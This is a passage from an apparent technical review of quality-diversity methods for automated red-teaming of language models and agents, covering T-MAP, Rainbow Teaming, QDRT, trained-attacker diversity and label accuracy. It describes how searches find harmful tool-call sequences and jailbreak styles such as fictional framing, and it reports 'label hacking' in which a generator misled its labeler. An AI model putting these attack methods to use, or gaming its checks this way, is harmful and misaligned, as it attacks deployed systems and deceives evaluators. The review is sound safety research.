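The mutator also uses a graph that summarizes all earlier runs. Each node is a tool, and an arrow from one tool to another means an agent has called them in that order. For each arrow, the graph records how often the step succeeded or failed and why. In a harmless example, an office agent might often succeed when it searches a calendar and then creates an event, but fail when it tries to create an event before looking up the calendar's name. The mutator would then steer later prompts toward the first order. A search that used only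 the agent's final message could not find this pattern.

The judge assigns each run to one of four levels.

- Refused: the agent makes no tool calls.
- Error: it calls tools, but the calls fail.
- Weak success: it completes only part of the harmful task.
- Realized: it completes the whole task.

A new prompt replaces an elite if it reaches a higher level. If the levels are equal, the judge compares the two traces and keeps the prompt that came closer to causing the intended harm. This combines the scoring and pairwise comparison used in earlier methods.

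The main experiment tested GPT-5-mini in five environments, with 300 prompts in each. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model, served as mutator, analyst and judge. The table gives the share of the 64 final prompts that reached the highest level. "Standard evolution" mutates elites as Rainbow Teaming does, without analyzing traces, and "fresh prompts" repeatedly writes new prompts without feedback.

| Environment | T-MAP | Standard evolution | Fresh prompts |
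|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 56.2% | 48.4% | 1.6% |
| Slack messages | 64.1% | 28.1% | 10.9% |
| Gmail | 46.9% | 10.9% | 3.1% |
| Web browser | 37.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| File system | 84.4% | 71.9% | 31.2% |
| Average | 57.8% | 32.5% | 10.0% |

Another method, which improved each cell's prompt using only that cell's own trace, averaged 15.6%. The search therefore worked better when information passed between cells than when it used traces alone. In a separate test, removing the graph lowered the rate of full success from 58.4% to 45.7% and raised the share of runs that ended in errors from 11% to 20%.

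The advantage over standard evolution was small for running code and large for the browser and email, possibly because browser and email tasks need more steps in the right order, where information about earlier tool calls would help most. Every method also ran for only 100 iterations, whereas Rainbow Teaming generated tens of thousands of prompts per search. Standard evolution might have narrowed the gap with more attempts, although its progress had slowed by the end.

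A full grid might still contain the same attack in 64 styles, so *T-MAP* also counts the distinct sequences of tool calls that led to full success. T-MAP found an average of 21.8 per environment, compared with 12.8 for standard evolution and 6.0 for fresh prompts. But it succeeded in 57.8% of the 64 cells, or about 37 prompts, so on average at least 15 of these used the same tool sequence as another successful prompt. Standard evolution had nearly the same ratio, with 12.8 sequences from about 21 successes. T-MAP thus found more kinds of successful run mainly because it had more successes. Two runs with the same sequence can still differ, for instance in the content or recipient of a message.

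T-MAP's archive sorted prompts into cells by risk and style, and the search used these tool sequences only for feedback and in the final analysis. An archive that sorted runs by the tools they used could keep a weak but unusual sequence as a stepping stone, whereas T-MAP replaces the prompt that produced it with a more successful one, even if the new prompt's sequence is familiar.

The success rates also depend on the judge, since the same model guided the search and rated the final prompts. On 96 runs sampled equally from the four levels, its ratings correlated at 0.83 with human ratings. That is reassuring, but the search could still have selected runs that the judge misrated. The test environments also lacked the permission checks and user confirmations that many real products have, so the rates do not directly apply to deployed agents.

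### Opponents that adapt

All these searches attack a fixed target, but developers repair their systems and attackers respond. Coevolutionary search improves both sides of a contest, so each has to deal with the other's latest strategies.

*Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) alternates between evolving two opposing sides, red and blue, without using a language model for mutation. The method first fixes 100 blue strategies and evolves red strategies against them, keeping a separate archive of up to 25 cells for each blue opponent. It then sorts the red elites into 100 groups by behavior, takes the best from each group, and evolves blue strategies against these.

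Their main test was a simulated battle between two armies of 160 units each. Every strategy is a behavior tree, a branching set of rules such as "if an injured ally is in reach, heal it", and mutation adds, removes or changes parts of the tree. A vision model converts video frames of each battle into a list of numbers used as the descriptor, so the researchers did not have to choose features such as speed or troop position by hand.

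An arms race emerged in one of three repetitions. The share of red elites with a rule to attack the weakest archer rose from zero to 40% over 16 generations. Over nearly the same period, the share of blue elites with a rule to heal archers rose from 1% to 30%. Neither rule became common in the other two repetitions, so a single search would have given an incomplete picture of how the contest can develop. In two other games, coevolution found stronger strategies than a search that evolved only one side, but it covered fewer kinds of behavior.

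These battles involve chance, but the search used the same random seed for every battle to make comparisons fair. This risks producing strategies that work only with that seed. To check for this, Anne and colleagues repeated one search's final tournament with a different seed. Individual results changed, but the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.96. The same check would be easy to run in other simulators with a controllable seed.

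*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and mutate programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. In the game, two or more programs share the memory of a simulated computer, and each is written to make the others crash while it keeps running. MAP-Elites sorts the programs by how many parallel processes each one started during the run and how much of the memory it used.

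In a first experiment, the researchers ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the resulting programs beat or tied 96.3% of these opponents, but a single one managed this against only 27.9% on average. Searching against one opponent mostly produced specialists, much as some adversarial prompts found against one language model failed against others.

In each round, the full method evolves a new program against all previous winners. Over the rounds, the programs did better against human-made opponents that they had not evolved against. Replacing the grid with a single cell significantly worsened the results, especially in later rounds, so the archive helped even though each round needed only one winner. Increasing the history of opponents from one previous winner to ten reduced the number of cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by 77%.

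Across 96 independent searches, the winning programs became more alike in how they performed against different opponents, while their code remained as varied as before. The trend was weak and visible only across many searches, but it suggests that programs with different code can behave similarly, which a measure of wording alone would miss. Convergence is acceptable if the goal is a robust program, but a tester who needs many kinds of failure would have to keep the archives from all rounds as well as the winners.

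### Populations of language-model agents

The flour market would combine features that these experiments tested separately. A language model would write the scenarios, the target would be a population of interacting language-model agents, and the archive would keep the worst failure of each kind. A literature search found no published experiment with all of these features, though one may exist.

Related work applies similar search methods to groups of agents for purposes other than finding failures. Srikanth and colleagues describe PLAN-QD (2025), which uses quality-diversity search to find prompts that make language-model agents collaborate in different ways. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses evolution with language models to search for rules of behavior that improve groups of agents, an application it describes as previously unexplored.

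*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports an experiment that evolved the design of a multi-agent system to reduce its failures. An automatic annotator counted the failures in each run, and the score was 1/(1 + number of failures). When the search could change the number and types of agents, it removed the agent that verified the others' work. This raised the score because verification failures could no longer occur. A search for harmful scenarios could inflate a similar count by creating longer runs with more opportunities for small errors. The share of orders left unfilled would be a safer measure for the market because it has a fixed maximum and describes the result that matters.

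The number of model calls would be a serious obstacle. If each of a hundred traders made 20 decisions a day and each decision took one model call, a one-day run would need 2,000 calls. Testing 300 scenarios four times each would need 2.4 million, not counting the mutator's calls. A tester could start with ten traders, but some failures might appear only in larger groups.

It is also unknown how many times such a search would need to run each scenario. In a population, one trader's unusual decision can change what the others see and do for the rest of the day, so a small random difference might grow. Four runs may be enough to rank scenarios in one market but far too few in another. Descriptors have the same problem. A tester might use the number of agents who came to believe a false price as a descriptor, but if that number varied widely between runs of one scenario, the scenario would have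 no stable cell.

These studies also haven't shown that stepping stones work for such populations. A scenario that misleads ten traders may be a good starting point for one that misleads fifty, or the larger group may correct the error. The experiments with MADRID and T-MAP suggest a test: give the archive search and a language model that writes fresh scenarios the same number of runs, then retest the best results of both with new random seeds. Repeating those scenarios with traders built on a different model would show whether the failures come from the structure of the market or from behavior specific to one model.

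## What behavioral descriptors describe and who assigns them

A behavioral descriptor can describe a scenario's text or what happens when the scenario runs. In the flour market, a tester can read the type of disturbance before trading starts, but can count the agents who believed a false price only after it ends. Descriptors can be prescribed before a scenario is written, as in Rainbow Teaming, which gives them to the mutator as instructions. They can also be measured afterward, from the finished scenario or its effects.

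### Text, response or events

In robotics, a descriptor usually records what a solution did. Flageat and colleagues give the example of how many legs a robot walks on. Language-model researchers still use the word "behavior" but often apply it to wording. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) defines an attack's behavior as its risk category and attack style. The style describes only the prompt's wording, so a role-play prompt keeps that label whether the target refuses it, answers it or misunderstands it.

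A risk category is more ambiguous, because it can refer to the topic of the prompt or to the harm in the response. A question about fraud might lead the model to reveal someone's private data. Wang and colleagues assign the risk category with a classifier that reads both the prompt and the response, but they assign the style from the prompt alone.

| The descriptor covers | Example for a language model | Example for the flour market | Known |
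|---|---|---|---|
| The input | Attack style | Type of disturbance | Before the run |
| The response | Kind of harm in the answer | What an agent tells a buyer | After the reply |
| The events | Order of tool calls | Number of agents who believed a false price | After the run |

MADRID and T-MAP used input descriptors, while *Digital Red Queen* sorted its programs by events.

A scenario's input descriptors stay the same each time it is run, but they only show which scenarios make the target fail. To sort failures by what went wrong, a search has to use descriptors of the response or the events. This takes little extra computation, since the search already has to run every scenario to measure its fitness. However, the mutator can't guarantee which of these labels a scenario will get. For example, it can write a scenario with ten misled buyers, while the number of agents those buyers go on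 to mislead depends on what happens in the market.

### Prescribed labels and the 64 cells

Rainbow Teaming prescribes its labels to avoid classifier errors and neglected categories, but its search never checks that a prompt fits its cell.

The final evaluation by Samvelyan and colleagues partly checked the assigned labels. Llama Guard counted an attack as successful only if the response violated the risk category assigned to the prompt, whereas GPT-4 judged whether the response was unsafe in any way. Llama Guard should therefore have counted fewer successes, but against Llama 2-chat 7B its success rate was 95% and GPT-4's was 92%. With the older system prompt that stressed safety, the rates were 74% and 51%. Llama Guard evidently counted many responses as successes that GPT-4 considered safe, so its results are only weak evidence that the risk labels are accurate. Neither classifier checked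 the attack style.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the mutator obeys the instruction about risk 80% of the time and the instruction about style 80% of the time, independently. The chance that a prompt fits both labels is

0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

In an archive with 100 filled cells, about 64 then contain a prompt that matches its cell. Another 32 contain a prompt that matches one of the two labels, and 4 contain one that matches neither. Reported coverage is still 100%. If someone sorted the prompts again by their true labels, the misplaced ones would fill some of the gaps. About 75 cells would be filled if the misplaced prompts were spread evenly over the grid, and fewer if they clustered in the categories the mutator produces most often.

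Independence is a strong assumption. The number of correct cells would be 80 if the mutator always broke both instructions together and 60 if it never did. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) tested the multiplication rule on requests with up to ten instructions about wording and format. Multiplying the rates at which six models followed each instruction in the presence of the others predicted the joint success rate with an average error of 2 percentage points at ten instructions. When the rates came from testing each instruction alone, the error was 34 points, because models often follow an instruction less reliably when they are given others too. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, kept to a line-length limit in 99% of cases when it was the only instruction and in 20% when there were five others.

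The 80% in the example must therefore refer to finished prompts. This matters for Rainbow Teaming because it rewrites the prompt once per feature, so the style rewrite can undo the risk rewrite. The models in that test are now old, and newer ones probably do better.

Checking the result with a language model may not reveal the problem. In one of Harada and colleagues' comparisons, 82% of responses followed all five instructions according to GPT-4o, but 57% did according to a program that checked the rules.

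Selection can make the labels even less accurate. The 64% applies to prompts as the mutator writes them, but the archive keeps those that make the target fail. Suppose the attacks a cell is meant to contain succeed 5% of the time, while prompts that miss the label succeed 20% of the time. Of 100 prompts written for the cell, about 3.2 of the 64 that fit the label succeed, and about 7.2 of the 36 that don't. Only 31% of the successful prompts then fit the label, so the cell looks like a weakness even though the target is fairly robust to the attacks it is meant to contain.

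### A language model as the labeler

Measuring the label after writing avoids this problem if the measurement is accurate. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) used language models to write new texts by language model crossover, rate their quality and place them in the archive. The aim was creative writing, so there was no target to attack, and the texts themselves were the solutions.

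One task was to write opinions about eating vegetables, sorted from negative to positive. Another was to write stories about a spy and a politician, sorted by genre (romance to horror), by ending (happy to tragic), or by both. The search asked a model which of the two opposites applied to a text and used the probabilities of the answers as the text's position on a scale. The single-feature archives divided this scale into 20 intervals, which were narrower near the ends because equal changes in the model's probabilities did not correspond to equal changes in the text.

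Bradley and colleagues compared quality-diversity search with four simpler methods. Two generated every text from the same three examples, in fixed or shuffled order. A third drew its examples from a growing pool of all earlier texts, and a fourth kept only the 100 best-rated texts in the pool. Over five runs of 2,000 iterations, quality-diversity search reached significantly higher QD-scores than all four on both opinions and stories.

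Those scores came from the same kind of model feedback that had guided the search. When people rated samples of five texts, the search's advantage over the fixed examples nearly disappeared. A QD-score based on human ratings and categories was 0.772 for the search and 0.767 for the fixed examples. People rated the texts from the fixed examples slightly higher for quality (4.1 against 3.9 out of 5). The samples were too small to show which method was better.

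The same study tested the labels by having six annotators, drawn from the co-authors and their colleagues, sort each of 140 texts into one of three categories, such as positive, negative or neither. Each text received two blind assessments.

- Two annotators chose the same category 73% of the time.
- The model agreed with an annotator 73% of the time.
- Where the annotators agreed with each other, the model agreed with them 82% of the time.
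- Where they also agreed that the text was not neutral, the figure was 95%.

So the model agreed with people about as much as they agreed with each other. But the 95% figure excludes the ambiguous texts, and much of a 20-interval scale lies between the extremes. The researchers merged the intervals into three groups for the comparison, so the study could not show whether readers notice a difference between neighboring cells.

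Another experiment supports the worry that mutators neglect categories. GPT-4 rewrote poems to fill an archive with a cell for each combination of five genres and five tones. When the instruction asked only for a different genre and tone, some cells stayed empty, including some for limericks. Naming a randomly chosen genre and tone in the instruction helped, but the results were only about as good as those from asking GPT-4 directly for poems of each kind. The prescribed labels therefore probably contributed more than the evolution did.

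### Prescribing a label and then measuring it

A search can target a particular cell and still check which cell the result belongs in, as Q-DIG does with its robot instructions. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) does this for programming puzzles. Each cell is a combination of skills from a list of 20, such as recursion or geometry. The search picks a combination, shows a language model three puzzles from nearby cells, and asks for a harder one that needs the chosen skills. A labeler model then determines which skills the finished puzzle needs, and the puzzle goes into the matching cell, which may not be the one the search targeted.

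The method filled up to 700 cells, far more than a version that used the same labels but gave the mutator no target. But its labels were only moderately accurate. On 60 puzzles that the researchers labeled by hand, 71% of the skills the model assigned were correct, and it found 75% of the skills it should have assigned. A puzzle is placed in the right cell only if its whole combination of skills is right. If the model has an independent 75% chance of finding each of three skills, it finds all three only 42% of the time.

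In early trials, Pourcel and colleagues also saw what they call label hacking. The generator wrote simple puzzles with descriptions that listed the requested skills, and the labeler relied on those descriptions. Because the resulting labels were rare, the search used these puzzles as examples more often, and the misleading descriptions spread. To reduce the problem, the researchers had a model describe each finished puzzle without seeing the requested skills. The same precaution makes sense for scenarios. A mutator asked for a dishonest agent might mention one in a scenario where nobody lies, and a labeler that knew the request would be more likely to overlook the mismatch.

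A wrong measurement can also remove correct solutions. In Flageat and colleagues' example, a faulty sensor records a fast robot as walking on three legs when it uses all four. The robot is then stored in the three-legged cell, and no robot that actually walks on three legs is fast enough to replace it.

### How well newer models label failures

Raw agreement depends on how many categories there are and how common each one is. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

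κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The three categories in the creative writing study were about equally common, so its 73% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.6.

Several studies from 2026 measured agreement on labels for failures. *AlphaDiana* (2026) used 17 codes to sort errors in the recorded runs of reasoning agents. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) labeled failures described in research literature and on GitHub. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) had three people categorize 536 failures of multi-agent systems and measured their agreement with a version of kappa for more than two raters. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, studied one error in mathematics problems, in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it.

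| Study | Kappa between people | Kappa between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| *AlphaDiana* | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | – | 0.72 (literature), 0.81 (GitHub) |
| *Repair or Resample?* | 0.57 | – |
| Beesetty, original instructions | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Beesetty, instructions written for people | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The last two rows differ because Claude Sonnet 5, which labeled the failures both times, received different instructions. The human raters' instructions defined the error more narrowly than the model's original ones and included an example and a yes-or-no question. When the model received the human version, its agreement with a native speaker rose almost to the level of agreement between two people. The problem had not shown up in judgments of whether the answers were correct, on which the model and people had agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.93. A tester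 therefore needs to check the labels separately from the judge's verdicts.

Even a careful labeler has trouble when categories overlap. In Beesetty's data, half of the failures showed evidence of more than one category, and the program assigned whichever it tested first. Depending on the order of the tests, the share of failures attributed to the error under study ranged from 26% to 76%. In an archive, this arbitrary order would decide which failures compete for the same cell. Human annotators also disagree; in *Repair or Resample?*, all three chose exactly the same categories in only 52% of cases.

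These results suggest that current models can label failures about as consistently as people, given clear definitions. None of the four studies tested the labeling of attack styles, and none used the labels to guide a search, where the search would tend to collect the labeler's mistakes.

### Labels read from a solution's parts

A search needs no classifier if it builds every solution from labeled parts. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* represents each solution as a "semantic genome", a list that names a main strategy, an optional second strategy, a text encoding and a persona. A program assembles the prompt from templates. Hand-coded operators replace the strategy or the encoding, change the structure, or exchange parts between two lists, so no language model writes the mutations.

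The archive has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six length ranges. The program reads the strategy and encoding from the list and measures the length of the finished prompt, so it avoids the kind of labeling error in the 64-cell example.

The search filled only 36 of the 216 cells, and coverage stopped rising after about 20 generations. The templates and the encoding, not the operators, determine the length, so many cells may have been unreachable. A fixed set of parts also limits the search to prompts its designer could already describe.

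A label can correctly identify a prompt's template and still have a misleading name. The "multi-turn" strategy, for example, imitates a conversation inside a single message, and the target replies only once. Only the main strategy determines the cell, so prompts with the same main strategy compete with each other even if their second strategies differ.

The study is more useful as an example of this design than as evidence about the models it attacked. It used a population of 30 for at most 30 generations, which gives a maximum of 900 prompts per target. Its judge searched responses for refusal phrases such as "I cannot", and a manual check of 50 responses suggested that the judge was wrong about 12% of the time.

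### Two wordings, one fault

Suppose the buyers in the flour market never check the date on a price list. In one scenario, the morning list reaches ten buyers an hour late, so they keep using yesterday's. In another, a dishonest agent gives ten buyers yesterday's list and says it is today's. The nine-cell grid puts the first scenario in the cell for late information and the second in the cell for a dishonest agent. The archive then shows two kinds of failure, although teaching the buyers to check the date would fix both.

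A descriptor based on events, such as the share of trades made at outdated prices, could put both scenarios in one cell, where the archive would keep only the worse one. That suits a tester who wants a list of faults to repair, but a tester who wants training data, or wants to confirm that a repair works under different conditions, would want both.

Scenarios with the same events can also have different causes. For example, trades at outdated prices could come from another fault, such as sellers being slow to confirm orders. The most direct test is to repair the suspected fault and run both scenarios again. If both failures disappear, they probably had the same cause. Fontaine and Nikolaidis confirmed their explanation of the stuck robot arm this way. The test requires a guess about the cause, so it is easier to apply to a finished archive than to every new scenario during the search.

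### One scenario, several failures

When the target's actions involve chance, it can fail in different ways on the same scenario. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) describes solutions like this as having a distribution of fitness and descriptor values instead of one fixed value of each. An input descriptor keeps the scenario in the same cell, but storing it as one elite with one fitness value hides the variety of failures. With an event descriptor, the scenario can land in a different cell on each run.

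Averaging over several runs does not always help. Suppose a false price list misleads 45 agents in half of the runs but only 5 in the other half, because someone notices the mistake early. The average is 25, so the scenario goes into a cell that describes none of its runs. The median is no better, since it can jump between 5 and 45 from one set of runs to the next.

Flageat and colleagues recommend that, among solutions that perform equally well, a search should prefer the one whose descriptor varies least. This makes sense for someone who needs a robot with a dependable gait, but a tester may want the opposite, because a scenario with unpredictable results can be an important finding. One option is to store the scenario in every cell that its runs reach, along with the share of runs that reached each cell. Rare outcomes take many runs to find. If an outcome occurs in one run out of ten,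 20 runs have an 88% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). If that many runs are impractical for every scenario, a tester could do them only for the final elites.

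## Whether explicit descriptors counteract mode collapse

Many testers use a grid of categories because they expect it to stop a search from repeatedly finding the same failure. Mode collapse is the narrowing of a generator or a search to a few similar outputs. It can begin in the language model that writes the scenarios, in that model's training, or in the archive, and whether the grid prevents it depends on where it begins.

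### Three kinds of collapse

A model that is prompted but not trained further tends to repeat its most probable answers. Gurkan and colleagues ran mutation chains in 2026, and most kept returning to a few program structures. Because no score guided the chains, that narrowness can only have come from the model and its instructions.

Training can further narrow the range of prompts a model writes. Some testers use reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker that specializes in writing adversarial prompts. This training makes whatever has succeeded more likely, so an attacker that could once write many kinds of prompt may end up writing mostly one kind.

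An archive can collapse even when all its cells are full, if near-copies of one prompt fill many of them. In the flour market, all nine cells could hold the supply shock at the opening bell, with a sentence added to each copy to make it fit its cell's label. Coverage would be 100%, but the tester would have found only one weakness.

### An attacker that narrows as it improves

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing of a trained attacker. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the defender was Phi-4-mini, both open models, and they trained against each other. For each of 96 harmful requests, the attacker wrote 16 prompts, and a classifier gave each one a reward r of 1 if the defender complied and 0 if it did not. The training signal for a prompt was its advantage over the others in its group,

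A = (r − r̄)/σ,

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. If one prompt in 16 succeeds, its advantage is nearly 4. If 12 succeed, each has an advantage of about 0.6. A lone early success therefore gets a strong push. Two successes in a group get the same credit whether they use the same trick or different ones, so the reward never favors a second trick.

To track diversity, Tava had the attacker write eight prompts for each of 26 requests it had not trained on. An embedding model turned each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Tava then divided the average distance between prompts for the same request by the same average for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means the prompts were as diverse as the untrained attacker's.

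After 24 rounds of attacker training, the three runs had values of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The first prompt succeeded against the original defender on 85%, 58% and 77% of requests, up from 4%, 0% and 0%. Near-duplicates rose from at most 4.5% of the pairs to between 13% and 21%.

In two runs, diversity first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level before declining, and it fell below 0.75 times the starting level only after ten or more updates. A developer who checked only after the first few updates could have concluded that training makes an attacker more varied.

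Prompt length may explain part of the decline. Longer prompts tend to lie closer together in the embedding space, and the attacker's prompts grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length. When Tava compared only prompts of similar length, the final values were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, a smaller but still clear decline. The decision to stop training was also made after seeing the results, so the published confidence intervals are too optimistic.

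In an automatic sorting of the successful prompts into seven strategies, prompts that framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% of successes in the first three training batches to 63% in the last three. But 13 of the untrained attacker's 20 successes had asked for the content in another format, so training partly replaced one most common strategy with another. At the end of training, the fictional framing accounted for 79% of successes in one run and only 32% in another. The mix of strategies narrowed sharply in only one of the three runs, although the wording narrowed in all of them. A grid of attack styles would have registered the narrowing of strategies much better than the narrowing of wording.

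The experiment had no comparison group with a grid or a reward for variety. It documents the problem without testing a remedy.

### The argument for a grid

The case for explicit descriptors rests on three premises.

1. Each cell has its own elite, so a strong kind of failure cannot displace a weaker kind.
2. Telling the mutator which cell to write for makes it produce kinds of prompt that it would otherwise rarely write.
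3. Prompts with different labels expose different failures.

If all three premises are true, a full archive of successful prompts is a varied list of failures. Each premise can be false while the other two are true, so evidence for one does not support the others.

### Whether cells protect weaker kinds

Under the replacement rule, a solution can lose its cell only to another solution with the same label. In Digital Red Queen, replacing the grid with a single cell made the results worse, which suggests that this protection helps in practice. But the rule prevents one kind of failure from replacing another only if the two get different labels.

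The market example shows how this protection can fail. The cell for one dishonest agent that misleads a tenth of the others holds the false price list, which has a fitness of 0.30. The mutator takes the supply shock at the opening, which has a fitness of 0.55, and adds a sentence in which an agent tells ten others a harmless lie about the weather. Even a careful labeler would put the new scenario in that cell, because it contains a dishonest agent and misleads a tenth of the market. The scenario then replaces the false price list because the shock leaves 55% of orders unfilled.

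Copying strong prompts across cells helps the search, up to a point. In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming with a version that kept each mutation in its parent's cell, so a prompt could never spread to another label. That version ended with a lower success rate. The full method does better because an attack that works in one category often works in another after small changes. But movement between cells spreads near-copies as well as useful stepping stones. Samvelyan and colleagues published only success rates for the same-cell version, so whether its archive was more varied is unknown.

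### Whether asking for a cell adds variety

Suppose there are ten kinds of prompt and a model writes its favorite kind 90% of the time, with the other nine sharing the rest equally. Among 100 unguided prompts, about 90 are of the favorite kind. Any given rare kind appears at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 1/90)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 67%,

so on average three of the nine are missing. If the tester instead asks for each kind ten times and the model complies 80% of the time, each kind gets about eight prompts, and the chance of missing a given one is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Labels are thus a cheap way to reach something a model can write but seldom does.

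An experiment in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, released in 2025 and revised in 2026, supports this reasoning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned small attacker models on example prompts, with or without an instruction naming the risk category and attack style. With standard fine-tuning, the instruction raised coverage of a 154-cell grid of these categories and styles from 57–61% to 70–74% across three targets. With GEM, a fine-tuning method designed to preserve variety, coverage rose from 60–73% to 75–83%. This stage used no reinforcement learning, so the instruction probably caused the gain.

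Asking a model for a prompt in a particular cell works less well than a full Rainbow Teaming archive suggests, because the original search never checked whether prompts matched their requested labels. When Wang and colleagues used models to judge which cell each prompt belonged in, Rainbow Teaming covered 40%, 66% and 46% of the grid on the three targets. Other differences, such as the seed prompts and the larger grid, may also have lowered these figures, but the results still suggest that requested labels can overstate coverage.

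Labels may also leave the prompts within each cell very similar. In the 2024 trivia experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues compared the normal search with one that used the same kinds of label but generated each question without a parent from the archive.

| | Parents from the archive | Questions from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 97% | 90% |
| Mean fitness | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.50 | 0.60 |

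The questions written from scratch were more alike, as measured by self-BLEU (word overlap within a set of texts), and they left gaps in the grid, mostly among short questions. Both versions used labels, so the difference must come from the parents, the existing questions that the normal search rewrites. They give the model varied text to start from, while a model writing from scratch gets nearly the same instruction each time. Some of that variety may come from human writers, because the normal search began with questions from a public dataset.

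### Near-copies under different labels

Samvelyan and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming against Llama 2-chat 7B with and without its similarity filter, which discards mutated prompts that are near-copies of their parent. The filter removed about 24% of mutated prompts. This ablation is the clearest test of whether prompts with different labels expose different failures.

| | With the filter | Without the filter |
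|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

The compression ratio is how many times smaller a standard compression program can make the archive's text, so repetitive text has a higher ratio. Without the filter, the ratio was about twice as high, and word overlap nearly doubled. The grid, the labels and the rule for replacing elites were the same in both versions, so the grid by itself did not prevent copies.

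The researchers attribute the copying to overlapping categories. A single prompt can belong in several cells, and the search reuses whatever works. They point out that this can be useful, because a prompt that works in every category reveals a weakness that does not depend on the category. A tester looking for such a weakness might even switch the filter off, although 99 successes out of 100 would then be closer to one finding than to 99.

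As in Tava's experiment, the version with less variety had the higher success rate. A tester who tuned the search only for success would therefore remove the filter and reduce variety.

The filter compares a prompt only with its parent, so two children of one parent can be nearly identical and still enter different cells. A grandchild can also return to its grandparent's wording. Comparing each new prompt with the whole archive would catch both cases with little extra compute, since BLEU needs no model calls. It would still miss paraphrases that use the same trick in other words. A self-BLEU of 0.42 is therefore evidence that the prompts are worded differently, but it doesn't establish that they expose 92 different weaknesses.

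A second comparison also held the mutator fixed. On the 100 behaviors in JailbreakBench, Rainbow Teaming's prompts had a self-BLEU of 0.51, while PAIR's had 0.74. The lower score suggests that Rainbow Teaming's prompts were more varied, but PAIR produced 20 prompts per behavior and Rainbow Teaming only ten, and a larger set of prompts about the same behavior is likely to share more words.

#### A reported diversity of almost zero

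A recent benchmark, *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), appears to contradict Rainbow Teaming's reputation for variety. The researchers, a different team from the one behind *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, implemented 37 attack methods in one framework and measured diversity as the average embedding distance between a method's successful prompts against GPT-5.2. Evolutionary and multi-agent methods reached up to 0.82. Rainbow Teaming scored below 0.001, which the researchers interpret as virtually identical prompts for different requests.

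Another possible explanation for the diversity score of zero is that too few prompts succeeded to calculate one. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 0.5% of requests to GPT-5.2. The benchmark's success rates come in steps of half a percentage point, as they would with 200 requests, so 0.5% probably means a single success. The formula averages over the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of successful prompts, and with n = 1 there are no pairs. If the program returned zero in this case, the score would be zero no matter how varied the search had been.

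That explanation fits the formula, but not all the published figures do. HADES, an image-based attack, has a diversity of 0.604 against GPT-5.2 and a success rate of 0%, which would leave no successful prompts to compare. The diversity scores may therefore come from different runs or from a different selection of prompts than the definition says.

The implementation could also explain the near-zero score. *OpenRT* applies every method to a fixed list of harmful requests, whereas Rainbow Teaming was designed to choose its own requests within broad categories. If the program built one archive and submitted the same elite for every request, the prompts would be identical. The published results don't show whether this or the lack of pairs produced the score. The same implementation succeeded on 73.5% of requests to Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 96.5% of those to Hunyuan-A13B, so measuring diversity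 on those targets would show which explanation is right. Until someone does, the near-zero score is weak evidence about Rainbow Teaming.

### Rewarding an attacker for reaching its cell

Descriptors can also enter the training of an attacker. QDRT, the method introduced in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, draws a risk category c and an attack style s, asks the attacker for a prompt x of that kind, and runs the target to get a response y. The reward is the average over responses of

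p(c | x, y) · p(s | x) · r(x, y),

where the first factor is the probability that the exchange belongs to the requested risk category, the second is the probability that the prompt has the requested style, and r is the probability that the response is unsafe.

Because the reward multiplies these factors, a prompt that succeeds in the wrong cell gets little reward. Suppose a prompt draws a response with r = 0.9 and fits the requested category with probability 0.8, but fits the requested style with probability only 0.1. Its reward is 0.072. A weaker prompt with r = 0.5 that fits the category equally well and the style with probability 0.9 gets 0.36. The attacker therefore gets little reward for repeating one successful trick after the request changes. Tava's attacker lacked this incentive to vary its prompts.

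QDRT also trains four attackers and divides the styles among them, reassigning the styles every 400 steps according to what each attacker tends to write. It stores earlier prompts in an archive that holds several per cell and trains on them again, so that training continues to include rare kinds of prompts that succeeded earlier.

The table gives coverage of the 154 cells. REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, rewards only unsafe responses here. GFlowNets trains a model to write prompts with probability proportional to their reward, which preserves more variety than always favoring the highest-reward prompts.

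| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with GEM, no cell named | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |

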